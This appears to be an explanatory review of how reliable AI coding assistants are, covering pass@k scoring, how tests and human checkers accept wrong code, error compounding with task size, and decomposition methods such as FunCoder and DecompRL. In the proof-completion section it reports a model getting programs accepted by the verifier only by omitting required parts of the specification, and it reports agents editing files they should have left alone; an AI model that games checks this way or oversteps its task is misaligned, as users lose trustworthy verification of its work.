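# How reliable AI coding assistants are on whole functions and on smaller parts, and whether users can tell right code from wrong

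## What it means for generated code to be correct, and how a check can go wrong

An AI coding assistant uses a large language model to write program code from a description in ordinary language or from code that a programmer has already typed. Some of the code it produces does not do what the user wanted, and this wrong code often looks as tidy as the right code. Anyone who relies on an assistant therefore depends on how often its code is right and how accurately a person or program checks it.

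### How much code a user asks for

Requests vary enormously in size. The table gives the usual steps, with examples from an imaginary program for a weather station.

| Size of request | What the assistant writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Line | The rest of the line that the programmer is typing | The formula for an average |
| Function | A named block of code that takes inputs and returns a result | A check for whether any two readings lie close together |
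| Class | A bundle of data with the functions that work on it | A sensor log that stores and sorts readings |
| Patch | A set of changes to existing code | A repair to the log, which was losing readings at midnight |
| Repository change | Changes that run through a repository, the shared folder that holds all of a project's files | Support for a second make of sensor in storage, display and tests |

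The benchmark *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) goes further than the last row by requiring an AI system to build a complete, installable repository from a single document.

A user can also ask for a large program in pieces. Decomposition means splitting a programming task into units, each with its own description. A unit is a piece of code, usually one small function, that the assistant generates and someone checks separately from the others. Composition means joining the units into a program that does the whole task.

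Between 2021 and 2026 assistants moved from the top of the table to the bottom. Older completion tools could finish a word or a line, but they could not write new logic several lines long (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, *Vibe Coding*, a 2026 review). In June 2021 GitHub, a company that hosts code, launched a preview of its assistant Copilot, which suggested whole lines or entire functions as the programmer typed (GitHub, 2021). Lahiri writes in *Intent Formalization* (2026) that the programmer was still the author at that stage and looked over each suggestion before accepting it. From 2023, editors such as Cursor let people describe a change in conversation and then review the result. Coding agents followed in 2024 and 2025. These AI systems edit files, run commands and tests, and submit patches with little human direction.

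An agent often submits its work as a pull request, a proposed patch that others can review before merging it into a project. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) cites a count of more than 456,000 pull requests by five leading agents over six months. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), citing GitHub's yearly report *Octoverse* (2026), says that 110 million pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's first draft, which was over 40% of the total, up from 17% in March. Constantin's *GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that Copilot can now run agents in several repositories at once. These figures measure activity, not the quality of the code.

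### One function, right and wrong

The close-readings check from the table is small enough to examine in full. In Python, a programmer names the function and its inputs, then describes what it should do in a docstring, a note in ordinary language at the top of the code. The assistant writes the rest of the function.

```python
def has_close_pair(numbers, threshold):
    """Tell whether any two numbers in the list
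    are closer together than the threshold."""
    for i in range(len(numbers)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(numbers)):
            if abs(numbers[i] - numbers[j]) < threshold:
                return True
    return False
```

Here is a second answer to the same docstring:

```python
def has_close_pair(numbers, threshold):
    """Tell whether any two numbers in the list
    are closer together than the threshold."""
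    for x in numbers:
        for y in numbers:
            if x != y and abs(x - y) < threshold:
                return True
    return False
```

Both versions must avoid comparing a number with itself, since that difference is always zero. The first compares each number only with those later in the list. The second skips every pair whose values are equal, so it also skips separate entries that hold the same number. With a threshold of 0.5, both return True for the list [1.0, 5.0, 5.2] and False for [1.0, 5.0, 9.0]. For [1.0, 5.0, 5.0], the first returns True because the two fives are zero apart, but the second returns False.

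A programmer who tried only the first two lists would keep the wrong version. Such code is plausible but wrong, meaning that it passes the checks at hand but fails the specification. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) uses the mistake in this code as its opening example, where it appears in a check that a language model might write for the same problem.

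### Correct against a specification

A function can only be judged correct against a specification, which is a statement, in words or in formal logic, of what the code must do. Lahiri illustrates this with a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one reader expects [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one 2. Another expects [1, 3, 4], which drops the 2 entirely because it was duplicated. The usual AI answer keeps one copy of each number, so it is correct for the first reader and wrong for the second.

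The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes the standard view of correctness as a relation between a program and something more abstract that the program is meant to satisfy. The entry also explains that a program may meet its specification exactly while the specification misstates what the users need. Comparing the code with the specification cannot catch this failure. In 1950, Alan Turing called the general case, in which a machine runs as designed but still does not do its job, "errors of conclusion".

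Even the docstring above doesn't say explicitly how to handle a list with only one number. Such a list contains no pairs, and both versions return False for it, but a user might prefer an error message. Gaps like this can count against an assistant unfairly if its code follows one interpretation of the description and the tests follow another.

One way to narrow the gap is a postcondition, a statement about a function's result that must hold whenever the function finishes. In the example, the postcondition would be that the result is True if two different positions in the list hold numbers closer than the threshold, and False otherwise. A computer can check this each time the function runs and, with suitable tools, try to prove that it holds for every possible input.

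### Unit tests and pass rates

Researchers mostly judge generated code by running it. A unit test calls the function with one fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) preferred this to comparing the code's text with a reference solution, because many different programs can do the same job and a wrong program can resemble the reference more closely than a right one does. Their paper introduced Codex, the OpenAI model behind the first Copilot, and HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The tests are hidden from the model while it writes, and a solution counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

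The usual score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k generated solutions passes the tests. The single-attempt rate is pass@1. To estimate pass@k for a problem, researchers generate n solutions, with n at least as large as k, count the number c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things from x. The fraction is the chance that a random handful of k solutions contains no passing one. Suppose 3 of 10 solutions pass. Then pass@1 is 30%, and pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 53%. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

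In 2021, Codex solved 28.8% of the benchmark's problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The best models now solve 95% or more with a single attempt, and Michels and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to faults in the benchmark.

A high pass@k for large k is less useful than it sounds, because someone still has to find a correct solution among the k attempts. Chen and colleagues tested a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions. For 77.5% of the problems, at least one of a hundred attempts passed. When they chose one attempt without tests, by taking the one to which the model gave the highest average probability, it passed for 44.5% of the problems.

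### Two ways for a check to fail

A checker may be a person, a test suite or another model. Its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong code that it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct code that it rejects.

The postcondition in the example from Kaufman and colleagues makes both errors, rejecting correct code and accepting wrong code. It requires the list to contain two *unequal* numbers closer than the threshold if the function returns True, and requires nothing if the function returns False. The correct version above returns True for [1.0, 5.0, 5.0], but no two unequal numbers in that list are closer than the threshold, so the check fails it. The wrong version returns True only when it has found two unequal numbers that are close enough, so it passes on every list.

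Test suites have the same two weaknesses. They cover a finite number of inputs, so, as the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1970, testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. The tests can also be wrong. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reprints a benchmark problem about recognising empty dictionaries in which one test expects True for a list whose first item is not empty. Every correct solution fails that test, and a particular wrong solution passes the whole suite.

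To test how often test suites accept wrong code, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, enlarged HumanEval's suites about eightyfold. They had ChatGPT propose awkward inputs, altered those inputs automatically to make hundreds more, and compared each generated function's output with that of a reference solution. They also had to rewrite reference solutions because they found 18 defects in the originals.

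On one attempt per problem, GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% under the original tests to 76.2% under the enlarged suite, and ChatGPT's fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. If we treat the enlarged suite as the truth, we can calculate the original tests' false acceptance rate for each model, meaning the share of its wrong functions that passed them. GPT-4 wrote 39 wrong functions out of 164, and 20 of them (51%) passed the original tests. ChatGPT wrote 60 wrong functions, and 16 of them (27%) passed. Both models are long out of date and the counts are small, but the false acceptance rate evidently depends on the code being checked as well as on the tests.

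The estimate also depends on how thoroughly someone looks for errors that the tests missed. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024) collected 557 wrong HumanEval solutions from six models, of which 19, or about 3%, had passed the tests and were found by manual checks. One was a GPT-3.5 function that returned an empty string for the input 0 when it should have returned "0". The models differed from those in the earlier study, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the manual checks missed many errors.

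### How far to trust accepted code

What a user finally wants to know is how much of the code that passed the check is correct. Three numbers settle it. Let p be the share of code that is correct before the check, a the share of correct code that the checker accepts (one minus the false rejection rate), and f the false acceptance rate. Correct and accepted code then makes up p·a of the total, and wrong but accepted code makes up (1 − p)·f. The share of accepted code that is correct is

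p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·f)

Take 100 functions of which 80 are correct, and a checker with a = 0.9 and f = 0.4.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Of the 80 accepted functions, 72 are correct, which is 90%. The check has halved the share of wrong code, from 20% to 10%, but it has also rejected eight correct functions that somebody will now rewrite unnecessarily.

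The same calculation is quicker in odds. Before the check, correct functions outnumber wrong ones by 4 to 1. Passing the check multiplies those odds by a/f, here 2.25, to give 9 to 1. If a and f are equal, the odds do not change, however careful the checker seems. For example, someone who accepts every function has a = f = 1, so their approval adds no information.

When p is 0.4, only 60% of the code this weak checker accepts is correct. Starting from the 90% in the table, cutting f from 0.4 to 0.1 raises the correct share to 97%, while keeping the same checker and raising p from 0.8 to 0.95 raises it to 98%.

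We should therefore ask how any way of working with an assistant affects both p and f. The amount of code in one request affects p, since errors grow with size, and splitting the task into units may affect it too. The value of f depends on who or what does the checking. We can't assume that people check reliably, since the programmers in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues misjudged about half of the incorrect assertions they saw.

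A better p can come with a worse f. In the 2023 figures, GPT-4 wrote correct functions more often than ChatGPT (p was 0.76 against 0.63), but the original tests accepted a much larger share of its wrong ones (f). Of the 145 GPT-4 functions that the tests accepted, 125 were correct, or 86%. For ChatGPT it was 104 of 120, or 87%. GPT-4 produced more correct functions, but a function that passed the tests was no more likely to be correct if it came from GPT-4.

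## How error rates rise as one request asks for more code

Codex, the model behind the first Copilot, failed much more often as its instructions grew longer, even when every step was trivial. Chen and colleagues tested this with 13 simple operations on a string of text, such as converting it to lowercase, reversing the order of its words or removing every third character, each with a one-line description and a one-line implementation. They joined several descriptions to make the docstring for a longer function, and joining the matching lines of code gave a correct solution.

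Codex's pass rate fell by a factor of roughly two to three with each added operation. At that rate, five extra operations would divide it by between 32 and 243. Chen and colleagues point out that a human programmer who can chain two such operations can chain any number. Codex also lost track of which operation belonged to which variable. For one docstring, it had to add 3 to y, subtract 4 from both x and w, and return the product of x, y, z and w. Its code never changed w and returned only z times w.

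Later models showed a similar pattern. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* compared the HumanEval problems that six models from 2022 and 2023 solved with those they failed. For every model, the failed problems had longer descriptions and longer correct solutions. For descriptions over 150 words, 64% of the wrong answers were irrelevant code, comments with no code, or attempts that missed the point of the task. But longer problems may also contain harder ideas, so this comparison can't separate size from difficulty. The string experiment separates them better because its long and short tasks use the same 13 operations.

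### What compounding alone predicts

Suppose that a program has n units, that each is correct with chance q, and that one wrong unit makes the whole program wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole program is correct is

q × q × … × q = q^n

| Chance that one unit is correct (q) | 5 units | 10 units | 50 units | 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59% | 35% | 0.5% | under 0.01% |
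| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Small differences in q matter a great deal in long programs. The chance of a correct program drops below one half at 14 units when q = 0.95 and at 69 units when q = 0.99. Cutting the error rate to a fifth therefore allows a program about five times as long with the same chance of being correct.

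Compounding also makes a checker's approval less reliable. The checker from the previous section accepts 90% of correct code and 40% of wrong code. If it checks single units with q = 0.95, about 98% of what it accepts is correct. If it checks whole programs of ten such units at the same acceptance rates, 77% of what it accepts is correct.

The formula assumes that a unit is no harder to write as part of a program than alone, and that failures on different units are independent. In real tasks, the success rate can be lower than q^n because units interfere with each other, or higher because failures cluster in the same programs. For example, suppose q is 1 for half of all programs and 0.9 for the other half. Using the average q of 0.95, the formula predicts that 60% of ten-unit programs will be right, but the actual figure is 67%.

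Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, therefore recommend q^n as a baseline to compare with results, not as a description of how AI systems behave. In their example, an agent makes each of four separate repairs with a success rate of 80%. If compounding were the only factor, it would complete all four 41% of the time. If it completes them only 10% of the time, something else is lowering the rate. The longer task may contain harder steps, or the agent's earlier work may make later steps harder, either by leaving errors in the code or by filling the model's input with a long record of the session. They measure the size of the gap, but not its cause, as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the expected rate to the observed one, which here is about 1.41.

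In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) assembled 100 chains of related, real bugs from Python projects, nearly all of them three bugs long. Seven models, each in three set-ups, fixed 58.9% of bugs on average when the human developers' fixes for the earlier bugs were already in place. The average fell to 36.5% when the agents had to build on their own earlier edits. Some agents had changed files that they should have left alone, and others had omitted supporting changes that a later fix needed.

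With the human fixes in place, the agents solved every bug in 20.0% of chains, which is about what we'd expect if each repair independently had a 58.9% chance of success (the cube of 58.9% is about 20%). Agents working on their own edits completed 17.0% of chains, well above the 5% that the same calculation gives for their 36.5% success rate. Their failures evidently clustered, as we'd expect if an early mistake spoils several later repairs in the same chain and leaves other chains unharmed. These figures are averages over models of different strength, so the exact match at 20% is partly luck, but the gap between 5% and 17% is too large to explain that way.

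### When a model can solve the parts but not the whole

In *CODEWALK*, Fang, He and colleagues (2026) tested the baseline by combining small problems into large tasks. Each problem had a known solution and an automatic check. A program that used no language model linked the problems that could be combined and followed the links to collect groups of N. It kept a group only if every problem was still unsolved in the combined task and the combined reference solution passed the check that would later grade the models.

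They did this for four kinds of task:

- **Bug repair.** An agent gets a real repository with N bugs and a list of failing tests, but no description of the bugs and no word of how many there are. Every bug shares a file with at least one other. In one pair, from a library that prints tables, both fixes belong in the same function.
- **Proof completion.** N functions in the programming language Rust form a chain, each passing its result to the next. The model must add postconditions and other annotations so that Verus, a proof checker for Rust, can confirm that the functions and the chain meet their specifications.
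- **Running time.** The model reads a chain of N functions and picks one of seven labels for how the running time grows with the size of the input.
- **Equivalence.** The model reads two chains of N Java methods and decides whether they always behave alike.

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. The last column is the cube of the single-problem rate, for comparison with the N = 3 result.

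| Task | Model | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 10 | Baseline for N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug repair | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 86.5 | 78.6 | – | 100 |
| | Kimi K3 | 82.0 | 61.5 | 43.5 | – | 55 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 43.5 | 17.5 | 6.5 | – | 8 |
| Proof completion | GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.0 | 69.0 | 35.0 | 0.0 | 83 |
| | Kimi K3 | 87.9 | 69.6 | 57.9 | 0.0 | 68 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
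| Running time | GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8 | 65.0 | 57.5 | 35.0 | 33 |
| | Kimi K3 | 63.8 | 60.0 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 26 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 53.8 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 16 |
| Equivalence | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 72.3 | 96 |
| | Kimi K3 | 95.3 | 87.8 | 90.5 | 73.3 | 87 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 79.1 | 57.3 | 50.0 | 10.8 | 49 |

In bug repair, the compounding of separate errors accounts for nearly all of the small model's decline, but not for the decline of the two stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed all 200 single bugs but failed more than a fifth of the tasks with three. Chance can't explain this gap, because a model with a true single-bug rate of 98.5% could plausibly score 200 out of 200, and compounding alone would still leave it with a success rate of about 96% on three-bug tasks.

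Fang and colleagues examined whether models failed tasks with several bugs because they couldn't fix the individual bugs or because they had trouble fixing them together. They looked at failed tasks whose bugs they had also tested one at a time, and counted an interference error when the model had fixed every bug alone but failed the combined task. Interference errors made up 8% of these failures for Qwen3.5-9B, 39% for Kimi K3 and 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

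The 100% follows from the definition, since a model that fixes every bug on its own can fail in no other way. The 39% probably includes some bad luck, because a model that fixes a bug once may not fix it on a second attempt. An interference error also doesn't necessarily mean that one repair damaged another. With three bugs, the agent had to work out several causes from one list of failing tests, under the same limits of 100 turns, $1.50 and 25 minutes as for one bug. The experiment shows that bugs are harder to fix together than separately, but not how much of the difficulty comes from conflicting edits.

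GPT-5.6 Sol fell furthest below the baseline in proof completion, where joining the parts creates work that none of them requires alone. Each function's postcondition must be true and also strong enough for the next function's proof to rely on it. At N = 3, 70% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed verifications had errors both in the code that joins the functions and elsewhere in the program. No model completed a chain of ten, although the baseline for GPT-5.6 Sol is 54%. For 19 of these chains, GPT-5.6 Sol produced a program that Verus accepted, but only by leaving out required parts of the specification. Here too, models were allowed ten rounds of repair regardless of the chain's length.

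On running time, by contrast, both frontier models score well above the baseline. One label covers the whole chain, so a model can misjudge one function and still choose the right label.

In the equivalence task, the overall accuracy combines very different results for equivalent and non-equivalent programs. When the programs were equivalent, GPT-5.6 Sol recognized this 97.7% of the time for single pairs but 45.8% of the time for chains of ten. When they differed, it was still right 98.8% of the time for chains of ten. A model can reject equivalence after finding one difference, but to confirm it, the model must rule out a difference at every step.

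An earlier experiment found this gap in single functions. For *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024) had GPT-4 write 100 new problems that each merged the ideas of two HumanEval problems, then corrected them by hand. GPT-4 could solve both original problems in 93 cases, but it solved only 50 of those combinations (53.8%). Claude 3 solved 43.2% of the combinations whose original problems it could solve.

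A merged problem may contain new logic, so Xia and colleagues also built 1,074 simpler problems in which one function's result becomes another's input. In one, the function must add two numbers and return the product of the odd digits in the sum. GPT-4 solved 75.2% of the combinations whose two parts it could solve separately, while GPT-4 Turbo solved only 47.2% of the combinations whose parts it could solve. If combining the parts had added no difficulty, these rates would have been close to 100%. All the models in this study are now far out of date, but the newer results on bug repair and proofs show that the gap persists in later models, though on harder tasks.

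### Why two problems in one context can cost more

A model's context is the text it uses as it writes, including its own earlier output. *Compositional Hardness of Code in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Rothberg and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical reason why two problems may be harder to solve in one context than in separate contexts. The paper measures difficulty by generation complexity, the average number of attempts a model needs to produce one correct solution. This equals 1 divided by the model's chance of success on a single attempt.

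Suppose a model solves problem A once in 4 attempts and problem B once in 5, and that the user can test only the finished program. If the model writes the two solutions in separate contexts, both are correct once in 4 × 5 = 20 attempts on average. Writing them in one context would also take 20 attempts if neither problem disturbed the other. Wolf and colleagues argue that it usually takes more. (A user who can test each part separately does better still, with an average of 4 attempts at A and 5 at B, because a part that passes need not be written again.)

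A model writes code in tokens, which are short pieces of text. At each step it scores every possible token and turns the scores into probabilities. If the context also contains a different problem, the scores shift. Wolf and colleagues treat this shift as random noise that is as likely to help the correct token as to hurt it.

Such noise still does harm on balance. Let P be the probability of the correct next token, and let X be the amount by which the noise raises the scores of wrong tokens relative to the correct one. The new probability is at most

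P / (P + (1 − P)e^X)

When a token is already likely, a harmful shift lowers its probability more than an equal helpful shift raises it. If P is 0.9, a shift of X = 2 cuts it to 0.55, while an equal shift the other way raises it only to 0.99. The model would get two such tokens right with a chance of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 without noise, but only 0.54 with one shift of each kind.

The losses multiply over the length of the code. For solutions that are long enough, Wolf and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

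N(A and B together) ≥ N(A) × N(B) × e^(Δ(L_A + L_B)/4)

Here N is generation complexity, L_A and L_B are the lengths in tokens of the shortest correct solutions, and Δ is a positive number that depends on the noise. The product N(A) × N(B) is ordinary compounding, as in q^n. The last factor is the extra complexity from sharing a context, and it grows exponentially with the length of the code.

To test this, they paired problems and drew 200 solutions to each from Llama 3 8B, a small model. Most pairs of HumanEval problems needed about twice as many attempts in one context as the product predicts, and some needed ten times as many. For most pairs of harder programming-contest problems, the factor was at least five, and for some it reached 20. The larger Llama 3 70B did much better on the same contest pairs, but had similar trouble with four problems at once.

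These results support the direction of the effect better than they support the formula. Wolf and colleagues used the probabilities the model gave to reference solutions to estimate that its chance of success falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every 20 tokens. Over 200 tokens, that would be a factor of about 22,000, but the measured factors were mostly below 20. One likely reason is that the theorem counts only tokens whose prediction is uncertain, and much of any program is predictable. Another possible reason is that the model would not have written those reference solutions itself.

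The theory also assumes that the two problems are largely unrelated. In a real program, the first unit often shows how to write the second. In tests by Jin and colleagues, a few set-ups completed more bug chains when they built on their own edits than when they started from the human fixes. The researchers suggest that a correct early fix had left useful context behind. Using separate contexts removes this help along with the noise.

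### Where models stood in late 2026

The old failure rates no longer apply to short, self-contained functions like those in HumanEval. Fang and colleagues report that frontier models also score above 90% on MBPP, a similar set of small Python problems.

Results are less consistent for functions that need specialist knowledge. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on functions for finite element analysis, a method of simulating physical objects by dividing them into many small pieces. Each model tried every task in five trials, with one attempt per trial, and could not run its code. The share of correct functions ranged from 32.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 87.1% for Claude Fable 5.1. Every task had at least one correct solution, but no model solved every task in all five trials.

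Success rates are lower for changes to whole repositories. In SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real requests to change existing software, the human solution adds or deletes 300 lines on average. Among the models that Jin and colleagues list, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 64.3%, and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. *SWE-Chain* (2026) had agents upgrade software packages through a series of releases, each built on the agent's own previous work, and nine combinations of model and tools averaged 44.8%. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that frontier agents solved fewer than 30% of 20 very long tasks, which took an average of 27 million tokens per attempt.

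*LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest changes. It contains 100 proposals for new features in big software systems, and the human developers changed about 5,500 lines per proposal on average. The agent receives the proposal, which sets out the aims and overall design, and must work out the rest. Anthropic's Opus 5 did best, completing 14% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had fixed every bug in the experiment by Fang and colleagues, completed at most 5%.

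A task counted as complete only if the code passed every test, so errors compounded here too. With its best set of tools, Opus 5 passed 52.7% of the tests for new behaviour and finished 26.3% of the separate parts of the proposals, but it completed only 14% of whole tasks.

All these scores depend on how good the benchmarks' tests are, and stronger models have since appeared. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) says the new models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. It gives no failure rate for such work, but 14% is probably too low for the best models at the end of the year.

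The large tasks are also hard for reasons other than size. On the 100 proposals, agents most often failed because they did not find all the places in the code that needed changing. When three of the agents also received a list of the files involved and a description of the functions to provide, their success rates rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, to 34% for the best, even though the amount of code to write was the same.

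## Generating code in separate parts, and when it helps

Agents that received a list of the functions to write did better on large proposals, and such a list is most of what a decomposition contains. A model can also write the list itself and then build a large program from units small enough to get right, an approach researchers have tested since 2022. Splitting has tended to help weaker models and to help on harder problems, while strong models often gain nothing or do worse. Much of the benefit also depends on generating several versions of each unit and choosing reliably among them.

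### From prompts in steps to plans written by a model

In the simplest form, a person splits the task. In *CodeGen*, Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2022) wrote 115 problems as series of three or more short prompts, none of which described the whole task. One series led up to extracting the user name from an email address. The model generated code for each prompt, with all the earlier prompts and its own earlier code as input. For comparison, the researchers joined each series into one long prompt.

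The largest model passed 47.3% of the time with separate prompts and 38.7% with the joined prompt. The smallest passed 17.0% and 5.8% of the time, respectively. Both forms contain the same instructions, so the gain must come from handling them one at a time. However, the two larger models gained nothing on easy problems. All these models are tiny by present standards, but later work has also found no gain on problems a model can already solve.

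In *Parsel* (Zelikman, Huang and colleagues, 2022), the language model itself splits the task into descriptions of separate functions, then writes code for each description. An ordinary program then tries combinations of the resulting functions until one meets a set of constraints, such as giving the right result for a known input. Later methods keep these three stages and differ mainly in how they plan the split and choose the final code.

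### Choosing the version that agrees with the others

Parsel needs a complete plan before the model has written any code. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Divide-and-Conquer Meets Consensus*, let the plan grow as the model writes. Their method, FunCoder, has four steps:

1. The model writes the requested function. Where a piece of the work deserves its own function, the model calls one that doesn't exist yet and adds a stub, which has a name, inputs and a description but no working code. To add up the common factors of two numbers, for example, it might call `find_factors` on each number and leave `find_factors` as a stub.
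2. FunCoder treats each stub as a new request and repeats the first step, until the model adds no more stubs.
3. Starting from the simplest functions and working upwards, the model writes 11 new versions of each function, now with the finished code of its helpers in view.
4. FunCoder runs the 11 versions on inputs that the model proposes, and keeps the version whose results agree most with those of the others.

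To measure agreement, FunCoder finds the share of inputs on which each pair of versions returns the same result. A version's score is the sum of its shares with the other versions. Suppose there are three versions of the close-readings function, two correct and one that overlooks equal readings, and that the mistake changes the result on only one of four test lists. Each correct version scores 1 + 0.75 = 1.75, and the wrong one scores 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5, so FunCoder keeps a correct version. This works without knowing the right answer for any of the lists, but if two of the three versions had shared the mistake, FunCoder would have kept a wrong version.

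Chen, Tang and colleagues measured what each step added for GPT-3.5 on HumanEval.

| Method | Problems solved | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One whole attempt | 68.3% | 887 |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 72.6% | 1,234 |
| Steps 1 to 3, with one version of each function | 78.7% | 3,343 |
| All four steps, with 11 versions | 85.4% | 5,402 |

GPT-4's score rose from 82.9% to 94.5% on the same benchmark and from 37.4% to 48.6% on a set of programming-contest problems. On the hardest group of those problems, it rose only from 1.7% to 3.4%.

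FunCoder used six times as many tokens as a single attempt, and whole attempts also improve if a user can generate several and choose one. The paper compares FunCoder with CodeT, which generates 11 whole solutions and selects one using tests that the model writes. With GPT-3.5, CodeT solved 81.1% of HumanEval. When Chen, Tang and colleagues replaced FunCoder's agreement rule with model-written tests, FunCoder solved 80.5%. Splitting therefore brought no advantage over whole attempts when the selection methods were similar. FunCoder's usual lead of about four points over CodeT seems to come from its agreement rule. However, HumanEval's problems are short, so they offer little to split.

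### Recombining independently written parts

*DecompRL* (Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues, 2026) developed Parsel's idea of trying combinations. Its model first writes a plan that lists up to six functions with their inputs, outputs and descriptions. It then writes each function several times, in a separate context that contains the original problem and the whole plan but none of the code for the other functions.

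Call the plan D and the code of the n parts I₁ to Iₙ. When a model writes a whole program in one go, each part depends on the plan and on every part before it:

P(D, I₁, …, Iₙ) = P(D) × P(I₁ | D) × P(I₂ | I₁, D) × … × P(Iₙ | I₁, …, Iₙ₋₁, D)

Here P(I₂ | I₁, D) is the probability of writing I₂ given that I₁ and D are already there. When the model writes the parts separately, each depends on the plan alone:

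P(D, I₁, …, Iₙ) = P(D) × P(I₁ | D) × P(I₂ | D) × … × P(Iₙ | D)

Generating the parts separately loses information. If one function returns a temperature in Celsius and the plan doesn't mention units, the model has no information about the unit when it writes the next function. But any version of one part can be combined with any version of the others, so a computer can assemble kⁿ programs from k versions of each of n parts, although the model has written only n × k pieces of code. For example, eight versions of each of six functions give 262,144 programs from 48 pieces of code.

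With only one version of each part, there is nothing to recombine to make up for the lost information. Decugis and colleagues therefore expect no improvement over whole-program generation on a single attempt, so any advantage has to come from many attempts.

#### An example with four parts

Suppose a program has four parts, the model gets each part right 30% of the time, and the program works only if all four are right.

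| Method | Calculation | Chance of at least one correct program |
|---|---|---|
| One whole attempt | 0.3⁴ | 0.8% |
| 33 whole attempts | 1 − (1 − 0.0081)³³ | 24% |
| One plan and eight versions of each part | (1 − 0.7⁸)⁴ | 79% |

The last two rows both take 33 calls to the model, but the 33 whole attempts generate more text because a whole program is longer than a part. With roughly the same amount of text as the plan and its parts, a user would get about nine whole attempts, with a 7% chance of success.

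The 79% figure holds only if the model's plan is sound and a test of the whole program can identify a correct program. If only half of the model's plans are sound, the figure falls to 39%. On average, 2.4 of the eight versions of each part are right, so about 33 (2.4⁴) of the 4,096 possible programs are correct. This 0.8% share is the same as for whole attempts, but each recombined program takes less computation to produce.

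The results therefore depend heavily on the test's false acceptance rate. If the test accepts every correct program and 1% of wrong ones, it will accept about 33 correct programs and 41 wrong ones, so a program that passes is more likely to be wrong than right. With a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, it will accept about four wrong programs, and 89% of the accepted programs will be correct. Testing the parts separately would mean checking 32 pieces instead of 4,096 programs, but it requires a good test for every part.

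The example also spreads the difficulty evenly across the parts. Splitting a program doesn't help much if all the difficulty is in one part. Suppose the model always gets three parts right but gets the fourth right only 0.81% of the time. A single attempt at the whole program is as likely to succeed as before, and 33 attempts still have a 24% chance of including a correct program. But eight attempts at the hard part have only a 6% chance of including a correct version.

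#### Results by token budget

Decugis and colleagues trained models to work this way with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. Here, the reward was for passing the tests. They used two copies of a model, one to write plans and the other to write functions. They first trained the planner while keeping the function writer fixed, then trained the function writer while keeping the planner fixed. For each problem, the planner wrote eight plans and the function writer wrote eight versions of every function. The researchers then ran up to 512 randomly chosen combinations.

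The table shows the share of 279 recent contest problems that Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, solved within a given number of tokens. Ordinary reinforcement learning (GRPO, a standard method) rewards success on single attempts. The variant in the next column rewards success in at least one of eight attempts.

| Tokens per problem | No further training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Trained for eight attempts | DecompRL |
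|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 50,000 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 100,000 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 500,000 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

One plan with eight versions of its functions takes about 4,000 tokens. At 5,000 tokens, DecompRL has therefore completed only one plan, while the model with ordinary training has made about nine whole attempts. DecompRL takes the lead at around 50,000 tokens and finishes four points ahead of ordinary training, but only two ahead of the variant.

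These leads are far smaller than the one in the four-part example, probably because many plans are unsound and many contest problems depend on one hard idea. As with pass@k, a problem also counts as solved in these scores if any candidate passes the hidden tests.

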